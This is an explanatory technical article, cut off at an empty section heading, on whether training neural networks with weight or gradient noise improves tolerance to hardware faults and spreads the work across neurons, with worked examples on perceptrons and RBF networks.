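# Training neural networks with weight or gradient noise to tolerate faults and rely less on single neurons

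## Faults, fault masking and reliance on single neurons

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. It uses many stored numbers called weights, and the hardware that holds them can develop faults. Memory cells drift, bits flip, and transistors slow down with age. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make networks less sensitive to such damage by adding random noise during training, either to the weights or to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. The usual explanation of why this should help is that noise spreads the computation over many neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, so that damage to one no longer changes the result.

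That explanation claims both that noise makes a network tolerate faults better and that it does so by reducing the network's reliance on single neurons. The first claim can be true without the second, so an experiment that supports the first does not show whether the second is true.

### Neurons, weights and the training step

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, write this as y = σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that sorts images into classes, the last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with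 the highest score is the network's decision.

Training sets the weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, so a smaller loss is better. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step computes the gradient g on a batch of examples and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

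w_new = w − η·g

Here η, the learning rate, sets the step length. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, and the chip running the network reads the same stored values for every new input.

### Faults and their effects

A fault is a physical or deliberate corruption of a stored weight, a neuron or a computation. The easiest fault to picture is a neuron that stops sending values, so the neurons that depend on it receive 0. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) calls this a crash.

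Other faults affect the weights. Some chips store a weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, an analog quantity that drifts over time. In *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, Fang and Wang (2026) model drift by multiplying each weight by a separate factor, and model the random error of reading a cell by adding a small number to the weight. A stuck cell returns one fixed value whatever weight it should hold. In digital memory, a stuck-at fault holds a bit at 0 or 1 permanently, and a bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, for instance after a high-energy particle strikes the chip. In *Investigating on Gradient Regularization for Testing Neural Networks*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2024) use stuck-at faults as the standard model of permanent damage and random bit flips as the standard model of transient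 disturbance.

A network can also produce errors when every stored weight is correct. Sarmadi and colleagues explain that transistors switch more slowly as they age, and a circuit can output a wrong result once a signal takes longer than one clock period to pass through its slowest path. In *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant design, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) list inputs, weights, intermediate values and arithmetic as places where hardware faults can occur. In one of their examples, a flipped bit in an adder raises or lowers a neuron's value by a power of two. They also note that in most networks only a fraction of the neurons are sensitive, meaning that a fault there causes a severe error. Most networks therefore rely on some neurons more than others even before any noise is added.

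A fault's effect on the output is separate from its effect on the hardware. If an undamaged network gives a picture the scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for bird, Bellarmino and colleagues count a fault as masked only if all of these scores stay exactly the same. If the scores change to 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the fault is non-critical, because cat still has the highest score. If dog scores higher than cat, the fault is critical. In looser use, a fault is masked whenever the decision stays the same. This difference matters when comparing experiments, because a training method can turn strictly masked faults into non-critical ones without making any correct answer wrong. Engineers also speak of silent data corruption, which *ISimDL* (2023) describes as an error that is both undetectable and unrecoverable.

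To measure these effects, researchers deliberately corrupt weights, neurons or hardware, which is called fault injection. Bellarmino and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 faults on 10,000 images each would take about 12 days for a fairly small network, at one millisecond per run, so most studies inject a random sample of faults. For the image network MobileNetV2, the same paper cites a result that 0.55 percent of the possible faults were enough for an estimate with a 1 percent margin of error at 99 percent confidence. Injecting faults in software takes the fewest resources, but it may produce unrealistic faults because it leaves out the underlying hardware.

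Fault tolerance is how well a network keeps its accuracy as faults accumulate. Reliance on single neurons is how much the network's output or accuracy changes when one neuron is gone. Researchers measure this reliance by ablation, removing a neuron or fixing its output at a constant. Setting a neuron's output to 0 is mathematically the same as a crash, but it is a poor approximation of a drifting weight and an even worse one of a flipped bit.

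### Where the noise enters

With weight noise, each training step begins by drawing a random number for every weight. The training software adds these numbers, which together form a vector ε, to the weights and computes the gradient at the disturbed weights. It then takes the noise away again and applies the gradient to the clean weights:

w_new = w − η·g(w + ε)

Each training step uses fresh noise. Fang and Wang simulate faulty hardware this way during training. They distort the weights only in the forward calculation, from input to output, and apply the update to the undistorted weights. The noise is additive if its size is the same for large and small weights, and multiplicative if it scales with each weight.

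Gradient noise enters later in the step. The software computes the gradient at the undisturbed weights and adds a random vector ν to it before the update:

w_new = w − η·(g(w) + ν)

Nothing removes ν afterwards, so a scaled copy of it stays in the weights. Over N steps with independent noise of variance s², these copies would add a variance of N·η²·s² to each weight if the gradient did not keep pulling the weights back. Gradient noise has also often been used for purposes other than fault tolerance. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in modern networks to Neelakantan and colleagues, who wanted training to explore more widely and overfit less, and who shrank the noise to zero as training converged.

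For plain gradient descent, weight noise and gradient noise differ only in whether the noise is later subtracted from the weights. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) studies a method in which each step adds new noise to the weights and subtracts the previous step's noise. If z is the weights minus their current noise ξ, the update becomes z_new = z − η·g(z + ξ), which is exactly training with weight noise.

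Activation noise, which some papers call feature noise, changes the outputs of neurons rather than the weights, so the next layer receives h + ε instead of h. Of the three kinds of noise, it most resembles a faulty neuron, because a fault also changes the neuron's output.

### One neuron or a hundred

Suppose that a correct decision needs an output of at least 0.5 and that two networks, A and B, each output 1 when undamaged. Network A's output comes entirely from one neuron, while network B's is the sum of 0.01 from each of a hundred neurons. Each neuron fails independently with probability 0.05, and a failed neuron contributes nothing.

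Both networks lose 0.05 on average, but the loss varies much less in network B. Network A's neuron gives either 1 or 0, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Each neuron in network B has one ten-thousandth of that variance, because variance scales with the square of the contribution. The variances of its hundred neurons add up to 0.000475, a hundredth of network A's. Network A makes a wrong decision whenever its neuron fails, which happens one time in twenty. Network B does so only if at least 51 neurons fail at once. The expected number of failures is five, and the probability of at least 51 is below 1 in 10³⁸.

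The example adapts one from El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, who take an average over n interchangeable neurons as the best case and an output that copies a single neuron as the worst. For a small failure probability p, the variance of the error is about p/n in the first and p in the second. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had earlier proved a guarantee that does not depend on luck. In a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons output values between 0 and 1, any set of N neurons may crash as long as

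N ≤ (ε − ε′)/w_m

where ε is the error that the user can accept, ε′ the error that the undamaged network already has, and w_m the largest weight from a neuron to the output. With 0.5 to spare, the formula gives 50 neurons for network B and none for network A. The largest weight alone sets the limit, so one dominant neuron spoils the guarantee for a network that otherwise spreads its work well.

These results assume that neurons fail independently. If the failures of any two neurons have a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because they share a power line, the variance of network B is about nine times smaller than that of network A instead of a hundred times. Tolerance can also improve without spreading the output over more neurons. If the single neuron of network A gives 2 instead of 1, its outgoing weight can shrink by 75 percent, rather than 50 percent, before the output drops below 0.5.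 The network then tolerates drift better but still relies entirely on that neuron.

A failing neuron may also send a large wrong value, such as −1,000, instead of going silent. This can happen when a bit flips in the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In network B, the other 99 neurons still supply 0.99, so the output is −999.01. Dividing the work among a hundred neurons doesn't reduce this damage, because its size no longer depends on how much the failed neuron used to contribute. The division also makes failure more likely. If each neuron independently fails this way with probability 0.05, network A fails 5 percent of the time, but network B fails whenever any of its hundred neurons does, which is 99.4 percent of the time.

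El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use the term "Byzantine", from distributed computing, for a neuron that may send arbitrary values. They prove that no network can tolerate even one such neuron if the size of those values is unlimited. If the hardware clips every contribution in network B to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, a faulty neuron can reduce the total by at most 0.02, and the decision stays the same even if 25 neurons fail in the worst possible way. Whether spreading the work across neurons protects a network therefore depends on whether faults remove contributions or make them very large.

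### Weight noise and the curvature of the loss

There is a standard formula for what small weight noise does to the loss. Add independent noise with mean zero and variance s² to every weight, and average the loss over many draws:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (s²/2) × Tr(H)

The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight changes by itself. The formula follows from expanding the loss around the current weights. On average, the first-order terms cancel because the noise pushes each weight up as often as down, and the terms that pair two different weights cancel because their noise is independent. This leaves an expected increase in loss of half the noise variance times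 Tr(H). Training with weight noise minimizes the left-hand side of the formula, so it favors solutions where the loss is flat.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) tested the formula on fine-tuned networks in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. They perturbed the final weights a hundred times, averaged the rise in loss, and found that the trace predicted it with an error of less than 3 percent. Training with plain weight noise raised test accuracy from 59.8 to 60.4 percent on aircraft images, from 76.0 to 76.3 percent on indoor scenes and from 61.7 to 62.3 percent on retina scans, which was no more than the scatter between runs. They suspected that the randomness of single noise draws limited the gains. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) similarly warns that the first-order term, though zero on average, can have large effects on training.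 When Zhang and colleagues used Gaussian noise and averaged the gradients at w + ε and w − ε, which cancels that term, accuracy on the three tasks reached 62.3, 77.4 and 66.6 percent. All of these figures come from undamaged networks, so they are little evidence of fault tolerance.

A small calculation suggests that a network can have a flat loss and still rely on a single neuron. In this example, each neuron has an input of 1, an incoming weight u, an outgoing weight v and no activation function, so it contributes u·v to the output. Network A has one neuron with u = v = 1, and network B has 100 neurons with u = v = 0.1, so both networks output 1. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and 1, the trace of its Hessian is the sum of u² + v² over all neurons, which is 2 in both networks. Additive weight noise with standard deviation s therefore raises the expected loss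 equally in both, to second order in s. However, removing one neuron takes away the whole output in network A and only a hundredth of it in network B. The next term in the expansion, n·s⁴/2 for n neurons, is larger for network B, so the noise raises its loss slightly more.

Theoretical results for simple models support the same conclusion. In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) show that small additive noise in a two-layer linear network acts as a penalty that favours low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. In another simple model, it acts like the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. They also find that the variance explodes when noise is added to all layers of a very wide network at once, so they recommend adding it to one layer at a time. These results don't prove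 that additive noise concentrates a deep network's work in fewer neurons, but they do mean that one cannot infer from a flat minimum that the work is spread across many.

Flatness also depends on how the weights are written. If network A has u = 10 and v = 0.1, it computes the same output and loses just as much when its neuron fails, but the trace rises from 2 to 100.01. Orvieto and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their study of anticorrelated noise, and caution against concluding that flatness causes good test accuracy. In their experiments, removing each step's noise at the next step led to flatter minima than leaving it in, which is a reason not to expect weight noise and gradient noise to have the same effects.

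The formula depends on where the noise is added and what form it takes. For activation noise, *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives a penalty from second derivatives with respect to the neurons' outputs instead of the weights. Multiplicative weight noise scales each curvature by the square of the weight, which does favour a hundred small contributions over one large one in the example above. A single fault may be far too large for any formula that assumes small changes.

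## Weight noise in small perceptrons: Murray and Edwards, 1992 to 1994

Alan Murray and Peter Edwards, electrical engineers at Edinburgh University, made an early version of the claim that noise spreads out a network's work. They studied small layered networks, known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with a view to analog chips, which multiply inputs by weights imprecisely. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards (1992) argued that random inaccuracy during training helps, although engineers had long held that any inaccuracy does harm. They derived a formula for its effect and predicted from it that a network trained with weight noise should tolerate faulty weights better, classify new data better and learn faster. A short letter, *Synaptic weight noise during multilayer perceptron training* (Murray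 and Edwards, 1993), presented a mathematical model with the same predictions, and a longer journal article followed in 1994.

### From noisy weights to two extra terms

During training, Murray and Edwards replace each weight T with T(1 + Δ), where Δ is a random number with mean zero. Every weight and bias has its own Δ. The noise is multiplicative, so a noise level of 10 percent changes a weight by up to a tenth of its size. Noise added to an input changes every product of that input and a weight, so the resulting errors are correlated, whereas weight noise disturbs each product separately.

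For one training example and one output, the error measure is ½e², where e = o − t is the difference between the output o and its target t. The first step of the derivation expands the noisy output around the undisturbed weights:

o_noisy ≈ o + A + B

Here A is the first-order change, the sum of T·Δ·(∂o/∂T) over all weights. B is the second-order change, which sums, over every pair of weights, half the product of their disturbances times the matching second derivative of the output.

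The second step puts e + A + B into the error measure by squaring it and halving the result. This gives ½e² + e·A + ½A² + e·B, plus terms of third order and higher, which Murray and Edwards drop.

The last step averages over the noise. As in the trace formula from the previous section, the first-order term e·A and the products that pair two different weights cancel, so only the squares of single disturbances remain. If s² is the average of Δ², the result is

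average error ≈ ½e² + (s²/2)·Σ T²·(∂o/∂T)² + (s²/2)·Σ T²·e·(∂²o/∂T²)

with both sums running over all weights. A full training set adds only a sum over outputs and an average over examples. The two new terms are the trace formula itself, written out for a squared error, with each curvature multiplied by the square of its weight.

The first of the two new terms sums the squares of T·(∂o/∂T), which measures how much the output changes when a weight T changes by a given percentage. Murray and Edwards call a weight's importance to the output its saliency. The term is never negative, so noisy training penalises every weight that affects the output. They expected this to favour networks whose outputs depend evenly on all their weights, with saliencies that are lower on average and vary less.

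Both expectations follow from simple algebra. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its weights matter less overall, more equally, or some mixture of the two, but only making them matter more equally spreads the work across them.

### Two weights that must sum to 1

Consider a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, two weights and no activation function. Its output is T₁ + T₂ and its target is 1, so the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well. Uniform noise of up to 40 percent, the highest level that Murray and Edwards examined in detail, has variance 0.4²/3, or about 0.0533. Both first derivatives are 1, so the penalty is

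(0.0533/2)·(T₁² + T₂²)

which is 0.0267 for (1, 0) and 0.0133 for (0.5, 0.5). Sharing the work halves the penalty. The average saliency is 0.5 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the scatter. The second derivatives are zero because the output is a straight-line function of the weights, and for the same reason the formula is exact here, even at 40 percent.

In this example, the penalty also tracks the damage from losing a weight. Removing one of the two weights at random from (1, 0) changes the output by 1 or 0, an average squared change of 0.5. Removing either weight from (0.5, 0.5) changes the output by 0.5, a squared change of 0.25. Training with small noise thus helps a linear network tolerate the loss of a whole weight, even though removal corresponds to Δ = −1, far outside the range of the noise. The same is not guaranteed for networks with nonlinear activation functions.

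The penalty in the example has the same form as weight decay, a standard method against overfitting that adds a multiple of the summed squared weights to the loss. Training without noise but with 0.0267·(T₁² + T₂²) added to the loss would give the same result. Either method would also pull the weights slightly below an exact fit. Minimizing the error and penalty together gives about 0.487 for each weight and an output of 0.974.

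Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, derives a more general version for networks in which fixed neurons feed an output through adjustable weights. Multiplicative noise on those weights adds a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the average squared output of its neuron. When some neurons are more active than others, this can spread the work more evenly than plain weight decay does. Suppose that two neurons have constant outputs of 1 and 0.5, and that their weighted sum must equal 1. The noise penalty is smallest with weights of 0.5 and 1, so each neuron supplies half of the total. The weight decay penalty, which doesn't depend on activity, is smallest with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, so the first neuron supplies 80 percent.

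In a network with curved activation functions, weight noise can favor larger weights, while weight decay favors smaller ones. For example, a hidden neuron (one between the inputs and the output layer) might have a single input of 1, an incoming weight T and a sigmoid activation. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The squared product of T and the slope is 0.0441 at T = 2 and 0.0011 at T = 5, so the noise penalty is about forty times smaller for the larger weight, whereas the weight decay penalty would be more than six times larger.

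Murray and Edwards predicted that weight noise would push hidden neurons firmly on or firmly off. They expected this to make the neurons insensitive to small variations in the input, which should help the network handle new data. This effect can help a network tolerate disturbed weights without sharing work among neurons. A neuron deep in the flat part of its curve hardly reacts when an incoming weight drifts, but the rest of the network may still depend on it just as much. In the example, the neuron's output rises from 0.88 to 0.99 as T goes from 2 to 5, so its failure would remove slightly more output.

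Some evidence suggests that controlling the size of weights improves fault tolerance even without noise. Sum concludes from his comparison of objective functions that weight decay can do this, and his survey reports that Parra and Catala used it to obtain networks that tolerate multiplicative weight noise. The survey also describes a cruder method by Cavalieri and Mirabella, who cap the size of each weight and, once a weight reaches the cap, accept only updates that shrink it. Bernier, Lopera and colleagues (2001), in *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability*, derive expressions for the rise in a perceptron's mean squared error when its weights deviate from their intended values, and these support the earlier conjecture that the size of the weights matters. In 1992 Murray and Edwards compared noisy training only with noise-free training, so their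 experiments do not show how much of the gain weight decay would have produced.

### The error term and the path of training

The remaining term multiplies the error e by the second derivative of the output, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose a sigmoid output neuron has an input of 1 and a weight of −2, so it outputs 0.12 when the target is 1. The error is −0.88 and the second derivative is positive, so their product is negative. The product is about six times as large in magnitude as the first-derivative term, so noise lowers the average error in this case.

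Murray and Edwards describe this as sculpting the error surface early in training, while errors are still large. A set of weights with a higher error may become preferable to one with a lower error if it lies in a promising region. They also derive the average update for a weight leading to an output, which includes a sum over all the weights in the network. They interpret this sum as a correction for the likely effect of the other weights on the output.

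The error term shrinks as the errors do. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras (2001), in *Architecture-Independent Approximation of Functions*, drop it from their analysis of additive weight noise. They argue that the errors are small at the final solution when the noise is weak, and that the second derivatives tend to be small when it is strong, provided that the network could fit its training data well without noise. On this view, the error term influences the path of training, while the first-derivative term shapes the final network. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* separately derives what noisy training minimises and also finds that weight noise favours outputs that vary smoothly with the weights.

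### Eyes, letters and missing weights

Murray and Edwards tested their predictions in simulation on two tasks. In the first, a network had to decide whether a patch of 16 by 16 grey pixels from a photograph of a face showed an eye. The negative examples were random patches from elsewhere on the faces. In the second, a network had to recognize the 26 letters of the alphabet, drawn in 5 by 5 black or white pixels, by switching on one output for each letter. They trained the networks with virtual targets, a variant of backpropagation (the usual method for computing gradients) that they chose because it converges faster.

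Murray and Edwards drew the noise from a uniform distribution scaled to each weight, with maximum levels of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. They trained 35 sets of weights for each level and task, 350 in all, so that a lucky starting point could not decide the outcome. As a network approached convergence, they lowered the noise smoothly to 1 percent. The penalty grows with the square of the noise, so by then it was 1,600 times weaker than at 40 percent. The finished networks therefore do not simply minimise the formula for 40 percent noise, and any large effect of the noise must have come from where the earlier, noisier training had moved the weights.

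Murray and Edwards tested fault tolerance by removing up to about a quarter of the weights at random and measuring how many training examples the damaged network still classified correctly. They had constrained the networks to remove some of the spare capacity that might otherwise hide damage. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more weights, and networks trained with noise withstood the damage better on both tasks. They call the improvement clear even for the eye detector, whose data contain much redundant information.

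Murray and Edwards also tested undamaged eye detectors on faces not used in training. Average accuracy was 67.9 percent without noise, 70.4 percent at both 10 and 20 percent noise, 72.5 percent at 30 percent and 75.4 percent at 40 percent. This rise is far larger than the gains of about half a point that Zhang and colleagues saw from plain weight noise in modern fine-tuned networks, although the starting point was also much weaker. The letter task has no unseen letters to test on, so Murray and Edwards instead added random noise to the inputs at four strengths. Networks trained with noisy weights also performed better on this test.

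To measure training speed, they trained the letter network from 1,000 random starting points at each noise level. Noise up to about 30 percent reduced the average training time, but above that training became chaotic and the advantage disappeared. Accuracy on the eye task was still rising at 40 percent, so the best noise level for speed was not the best for accuracy. Edwards is more cautious about the prediction on training speed than about the other two in his doctoral thesis, *Analogue imprecision in MLPs implications and learning improvements* (1994). He reports better fault tolerance and generalisation, but a better learning path only "under certain conditions".

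The thesis also finds that precision matters much less than accuracy for a variety of problems. In engineering usage, an imprecise multiplier scatters its results around the right value, while an inaccurate one is wrong on average. The derivation relies on errors that average to zero. If a chip always multiplied 10 percent too low, Δ would have a mean of −0.1, and the first-order term e·A would no longer cancel. A stuck or missing weight also causes a one-sided error, so tolerance of it does not follow directly from an average over zero-mean noise.

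### Spread over weights or over neurons

The removal experiments support the claim that weight noise improves fault tolerance, at least in small simulated networks, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. Murray and Edwards predicted lower and more even saliencies, but did not report measuring either in the 1992 paper. They inferred the more distributed representation from the formula and treated the better removal curves as its visible result. Those curves would also improve if every weight mattered less but a few still mattered far more than the rest, or if the hidden neurons had moved into the flat parts of their activation curves.

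Removing weights is also a poor substitute for removing neurons. A hidden neuron in the letter network can influence 26 outputs, so silencing it this way requires removing all 26 of its outgoing weights. When a random quarter of the weights is removed, the chance of this happening to any given neuron is about 2 in 10¹⁶, so the tests almost never reproduced the loss of a whole neuron. Séquin and Clay had already trained networks with stuck neurons, which is more directly relevant to reliance on single neurons.

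Because Murray and Edwards measured damage on the training examples, their curves show how well a network retains what it has learned, but a damaged eye detector might still do badly on new faces. They acknowledge that their expansion formula is not quantitatively valid at 40 percent noise, the level at which they report the highest accuracy on new faces. The formula can suggest the direction of an effect at that level, but it cannot explain the effect's size.

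In *Towards Optimally Distributed Computation*, Edwards and Murray (1998) replaced noise with penalties on weight saliency, a measure of each weight's importance, to spread the computation "thinly and evenly" through the network. They report that simulations on one artificial and one real-world task confirmed the expected benefits for fault tolerance and generalisation. This is better evidence that the distribution of saliency matters than the noise experiments provide, because the method acts on saliency directly. Some doubt remains about the cause, since constraining saliency can lower its average as well as even it out. In *Fault-Tolerance via Weight Noise in Analog VLSI Implementations of MLP*, published the same year, Edwards and Murray (1998) took weight noise from simulation to a case study with EPSILON, an analog chip.

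Ruiz de Angulo and Torras studied how additive, rather than multiplicative, weight noise affects individual hidden neurons. Instead of drawing random numbers, they added the first-derivative penalty to the loss and trained until the weights settled. In one experiment, stronger noise left fewer neurons in use. Networks with 6 and 12 hidden neurons learned the sine of the sum of two inputs from 30 imprecise measurements. At a noise level equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.11, only four neurons kept nonzero weights. Three remained between about 0.16 and 0.23, two between 0.26 and 0.30, and one at higher levels. Apart from one run that got stuck, the larger network ended up with the same remaining neurons as the smaller one.

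Other runs, with 25 measurements of the same function and a standard deviation of 0.2, had the opposite result. Five of the 6 neurons in the smaller network became copies of one another, as did 11 of the 12 in the larger one. Each copy in the larger network had smaller weights, so losing one would have done less damage.

Ruiz de Angulo and Torras trace the difference to the shape of each neuron's response over the training data. Several weak copies can replace a nearly linear neuron without changing the output, and such copies tend to fill the whole network. A strongly nonlinear neuron often has no copies, or appears in a fixed number of copies regardless of network size. They argue that splitting a linear neuron also lowers the penalty, although the earlier comparison of networks A and B gives a tie for an exactly linear neuron. Their experiments concern function approximation, not damage,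 and multiplicative noise favors sharing more strongly. Even so, the experiments show that weight noise does not always make a network use more of its neurons.

Murray and Edwards wrote in 1992 that their results appeared to be "perfectly general" for every training scheme that adjusts weights in small steps, but their two small tasks could not establish this. Part of the problem is treating the average error under noise as the quantity that noisy training minimises, which *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* later identified as a source of misconceptions in this field.

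## When weight noise changes nothing: radial basis function networks

Training with weight noise can minimise a different quantity from the average error of a network with noisy weights. The difference is easiest to see in a radial basis function (RBF) network, where a short calculation gives both quantities. In *On Weight-Noise-Injection Training*, Ho, Leung and Sum (2008) concluded that injecting weight noise while training such a network cannot make it more tolerant of faults. Two years later they extended the analysis to six ways of injecting noise or faults.

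### Fixed bumps and trained weights

An RBF network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron responds most strongly to inputs at a particular point, its centre, and its response falls away on either side in a bell-shaped bump. For a single input x, a neuron with centre c_i outputs

φ_i(x) = exp(−(x − c_i)²/σ)

where σ sets the width of the bump. With a centre of 2 and σ = 1, the output is 1 at x = 2, 0.37 at x = 1 or 3, and 0.02 at x = 0 or 4. The network multiplies each bump by a weight θ_i and adds up the results:

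f(x) = Σ θ_i·φ_i(x)

Training adjusts only the weights and leaves the centres and widths fixed. The output is linear in each weight, even when it is a very wavy function of x.

Suppose the finished network will run on hardware that disturbs its weights with noise of variance s². The goal is then to minimise the average squared error of the disturbed network. If the noise is additive, this average is the ordinary squared error plus s²·Σφ_i². The second term doesn't contain the weights, so no choice of weights can reduce it. If the noise is multiplicative, the extra term is s²·Σθ_i²·φ_i², the penalty that Sum derived. The choice of weights in an RBF network can therefore reduce the error added by multiplicative noise, but not the error added by additive noise.

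As an example of multiplicative noise, Sum rounded 10,000 random numbers between −4 and 4 to an 8-bit format with steps of 1/32. The relative errors had a variance of 0.0054. However, rounding to equal steps is closer to additive noise, because the largest possible error is 1/64 for large and small numbers alike. About 70 percent of the variance comes from the few numbers that round to zero, which have a relative error of 100 percent. On hardware that rounds this way, the multiplicative model probably overstates how much choosing better weights could help.

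### Averaging the update

Noise injection takes one training example (x, y) at a time, computes the output with noisy weights θ̃ and applies the resulting step to the clean weights:

θ_i,new = θ_i + η·(y − Σ θ̃_j·φ_j)·φ_i

The noise appears only once, inside the sum, and has a mean of zero. Averaging over it replaces each θ̃_j with θ_j:

average step = η·(y − f(x))·φ_i

This is the same step that training without noise would take, whether the noise is additive or multiplicative. Ho, Leung and Sum (2010) prove in *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms* that the weights converge with probability one and that the rule minimises the plain mean squared error.

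Their conclusion is correct, but only for a narrow setting. The noise cancels because the gradient is linear in the weights. It would not be linear if training also moved the centres, or if it used a loss such as the logistic loss, which is common in classification, instead of the squared error. The calculation also assumes that the software removes the noise from the weights after each step, whereas gradient noise stays in them.

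The two-weight network from the previous section is also linear in its weights, so the same argument applies. Both of its inputs are 1, and its weights must sum to 1. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0), with noise of plus or minus 40 percent and a learning rate of 0.1. When the noise raises the first weight, the output is 1.4 and both clean weights fall by 0.04; when it lowers the first weight, both rise by 0.04. These steps cancel on average. Every step also changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1. The average error under noise is lower at (0.5, 0.5) than at (1, 0), but this training rule never moves the weights towards (0.5, 0.5).

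To reach the even split, training has to minimise the average error by differentiating it with respect to the clean weight T. The noisy weight is T(1 + Δ), so the chain rule multiplies the derivative by 1 + Δ. With this factor, the first weight falls by 0.056 when the noise is +40 percent and rises by only 0.024 when it is −40 percent, an average fall of 0.016. The output then drops below its target, and the ordinary error correction raises both weights. Over many steps, the first weight shrinks and the second grows until both settle near 0.46. For additive noise the factor is 1, so leaving it out has no effect.

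Two programs can therefore inject identical noise but produce different trained networks. Automatic differentiation includes the factor if the programmer writes the noise into the network's calculation, but omits it if the programmer overwrites the weights with noisy copies, computes the gradient and then restores the originals.

The same distinction explains why noise on the neurons works when noise on the weights does not. Multiplying φ_i by 1 + Δ gives the same noisy product, θ_i·φ_i·(1 + Δ), as multiplying the weight. But the update for θ_i also contains φ_i, so the noise appears twice, and its square doesn't average to zero. Ho and colleagues find that this rule minimises the squared error plus a penalty, as do random disconnection of weights and random failure of neurons, with or without weight decay. Additive input noise gives the classical Tikhonov penalty. *Regularization Effect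 of Random Node Fault/Noise on Gradient Descent Learning Algorithm* (2021) shows that training an RBF network with faults or noise on the neurons minimises the average error of a network with the same disturbance.

### Adding the missing penalty

Because the penalty for multiplicative noise is known, an engineer can add it to the loss instead of injecting noise. For fixed bumps, Sum finds the best weights by solving a set of linear equations. In *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2015) propose a rule that learns from one example at a time and does aim to minimize the average error of the noisy network. They prove that it converges if the learning rate is below 2/(s² + M), where M is the largest value of Σφ_i² over the training inputs. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights approach the optimum.

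Wang, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *l0-norm Based Algorithm for Training Fault Tolerant RBF Networks and Selecting Centers*, treat hardware that both disturbs the weights and disconnects each one with probability P. Apart from constants, the average error is then the squared error plus

(P + s²)·Σ θ_i²·avg(φ_i²) − P·avg(f²)

where avg is the average over the training inputs. The first part penalises large individual contributions, and the second rewards a large total output. Together they favour a total made up of many small contributions. Wang and colleagues also limit the number of bumps, which keeps the network small but leaves fewer neurons to share the work. In their simulations with both kinds of fault, the method outperformed many existing ones.

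Explicit penalties can also help ordinary networks. In *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) compared a regularised network with an overfitted one of the same design. At a fault rate of 50 percent in the fully connected layers, the regularised network was 84.8 percent accurate and the overfitted one 54.5 percent. They infer that regularisation gives all neurons equal importance, because the standard deviation of the weights was 0.048 in the regularised network and 0.452 in the overfitted one. But dividing every weight by ten would also cut the standard deviation tenfold, without making the weights any more equal. They also say that adding noise to weights is equivalent to a Tikhonov penalty, which is not true of RBF networks.

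### Perceptrons with hidden layers

A perceptron's output is a nonlinear function of its hidden weights. The slope of a sigmoid neuron depends on the incoming weight, so noise in that weight changes both the error and the derivative that multiplies it. The average of their product differs from the noise-free step, so weight noise can affect a perceptron even when the programmer leaves out the factor 1 + Δ.

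In *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011), Ho, Leung and Sum show that injecting additive noise into a perceptron's weights minimises its average error under that noise, which consists of the squared error and a smoothing penalty. Injecting multiplicative noise does not minimise the corresponding average error. Murray and Edwards' expansion describes how small multiplicative noise affects a perceptron's error, but it is therefore not the objective that the standard injection rule minimises. *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for noise that is always present in the weights during training, and supports it with simulations on a simple regression task and on handwritten digits.

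The size of the discrepancy follows from the chain rule. To second order in the noise, the average gradient for a weight T under multiplicative injection is the gradient of the average error minus

s²·T·H_TT

where H_TT is the curvature of the loss along that weight. Where this curvature is positive, the missing term would have pulled the weight towards zero. In an RBF network, it accounts for the entire effect of the penalty, so nothing remains. Sum, Leung and Ho (2012), in *Convergence Analyses on On-Line Weight Noise Injection-Based Training Algorithms for MLPs*, study the convergence of weight noise combined with weight decay, which supplies a similar pull, though one that ignores the curvature.

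### Incoming and outgoing weights

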